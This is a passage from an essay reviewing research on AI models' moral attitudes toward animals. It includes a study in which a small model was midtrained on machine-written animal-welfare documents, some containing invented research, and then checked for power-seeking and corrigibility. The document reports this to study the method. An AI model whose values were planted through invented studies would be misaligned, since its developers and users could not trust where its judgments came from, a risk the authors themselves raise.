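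The medicine dilemmas suggest a reason. When a human and a chimpanzee had equal minds, every model was indifferent between them. When the chimpanzee had the better mind, five of seven models favoured it, and the other two were indifferent. People favoured the human every time. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively conclude that the models give more weight to mental capacity than to species, which would put them closer to Kagan than to the public. The models also strongly favoured the more capable of two humans, while people showed only a weak preference. Favouring more capable humans is the implication for disabled people that makes hierarchicalism hard to accept.

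But mental capacity doesn't explain how the models wrote about food. The researchers asked four models to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating various animals. With cats, dogs and dolphins, the models objected or refused 95% of the time. With pigs, cows and chickens, they went along 59% of the time on average, often using euphemisms. The gap between a dog's mind and a pig's is too small to justify this difference. Custom explains it much better, as it would for most people.

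The newest model dates from mid-2025, so current ones may behave differently. The questionnaires were probably also in some of the models' training data. Even so, the study is weak evidence against the hope that making AI systems serve humans well will automatically make them good for animals. It provides less evidence about whether reflection will help. Of two related DeepSeek models, the one trained to reason at length rated more of the statements wrong, but OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini ranked second from last.

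### Training a model on animal-welfare documents

Instead of waiting for reflection, developers could try to train concern for animals into a model. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tested whether this works and lasts, using a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. They made two training sets of roughly 2,500 to 3,000 examples each. One contained long documents resembling reports and policy papers, in which respected institutions treat animal welfare as part of good decision-making. The other contained questions with compassionate answers, the usual format for teaching a chatbot how to respond.

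To measure the effect, they wrote a test of 26 questions on subjects such as farming, wildlife management and imaginary species. Another AI model graded each answer pass or fail on up to 13 criteria, including whether it acknowledged the evidence for sentience and whether it offered less harmful alternatives. A model that refused to discuss the subject scored badly. The researchers then continued training both models on ordinary examples unrelated to animals, as a company would before releasing a product, and tested them again.

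| Ordinary training examples added afterwards | Model trained on documents | Model trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents worked far better at first, but the advantage had almost vanished after 5,000 ordinary examples. Companies use much more ordinary training than that, but they could also use many more animal documents, and nobody yet knows which would have the larger effect at full scale. A different kind of later training, in which an AI system scores the model's practice answers for helpfulness, did not reduce compassion in a related experiment.

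The early gap also exaggerates the advantage of documents over questions and answers, because the document model trained on about 5.1 million words and word fragments about compassion, 27 times as many as the 0.19 million for the question-and-answer model. The researchers also used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both to write the documents and to mark the answers, so it may have given higher marks to answers that resembled its own writing. When they compared documents from different AI models, the ones from Gemini produced the highest scores (46.7%, against 38.4% for Claude and 37.3% for Grok).

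More encouragingly, the model trained on the animal documents became more compassionate towards humans than one trained on documents about urban density, even though the animal documents never mentioned humans. This effect persisted after ordinary training. The animal documents also had no significant effect on tests of power-seeking, willingness to accept correction, or resistance to harmful requests. At least in this small model, then, concern for animals did not compete with concern for people. But the test did not include choices between hens and children, where donors find that the two compete.

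The method works around the disagreement even more thoroughly than a cage-free campaign does. The documents presented welfare as something that competent institutions naturally consider, without ever saying that anyone ought to care about animals. Some included invented research showing that helpful and honest AI systems develop empathy for nonhuman beings. Advocates who would object to a meat company training a chatbot on invented studies of contented pigs have reason to object to this too. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge that the technique can instil bad values as easily as good ones, and call for AI companies to disclose such training and let a wide range of people help decide which values to include.
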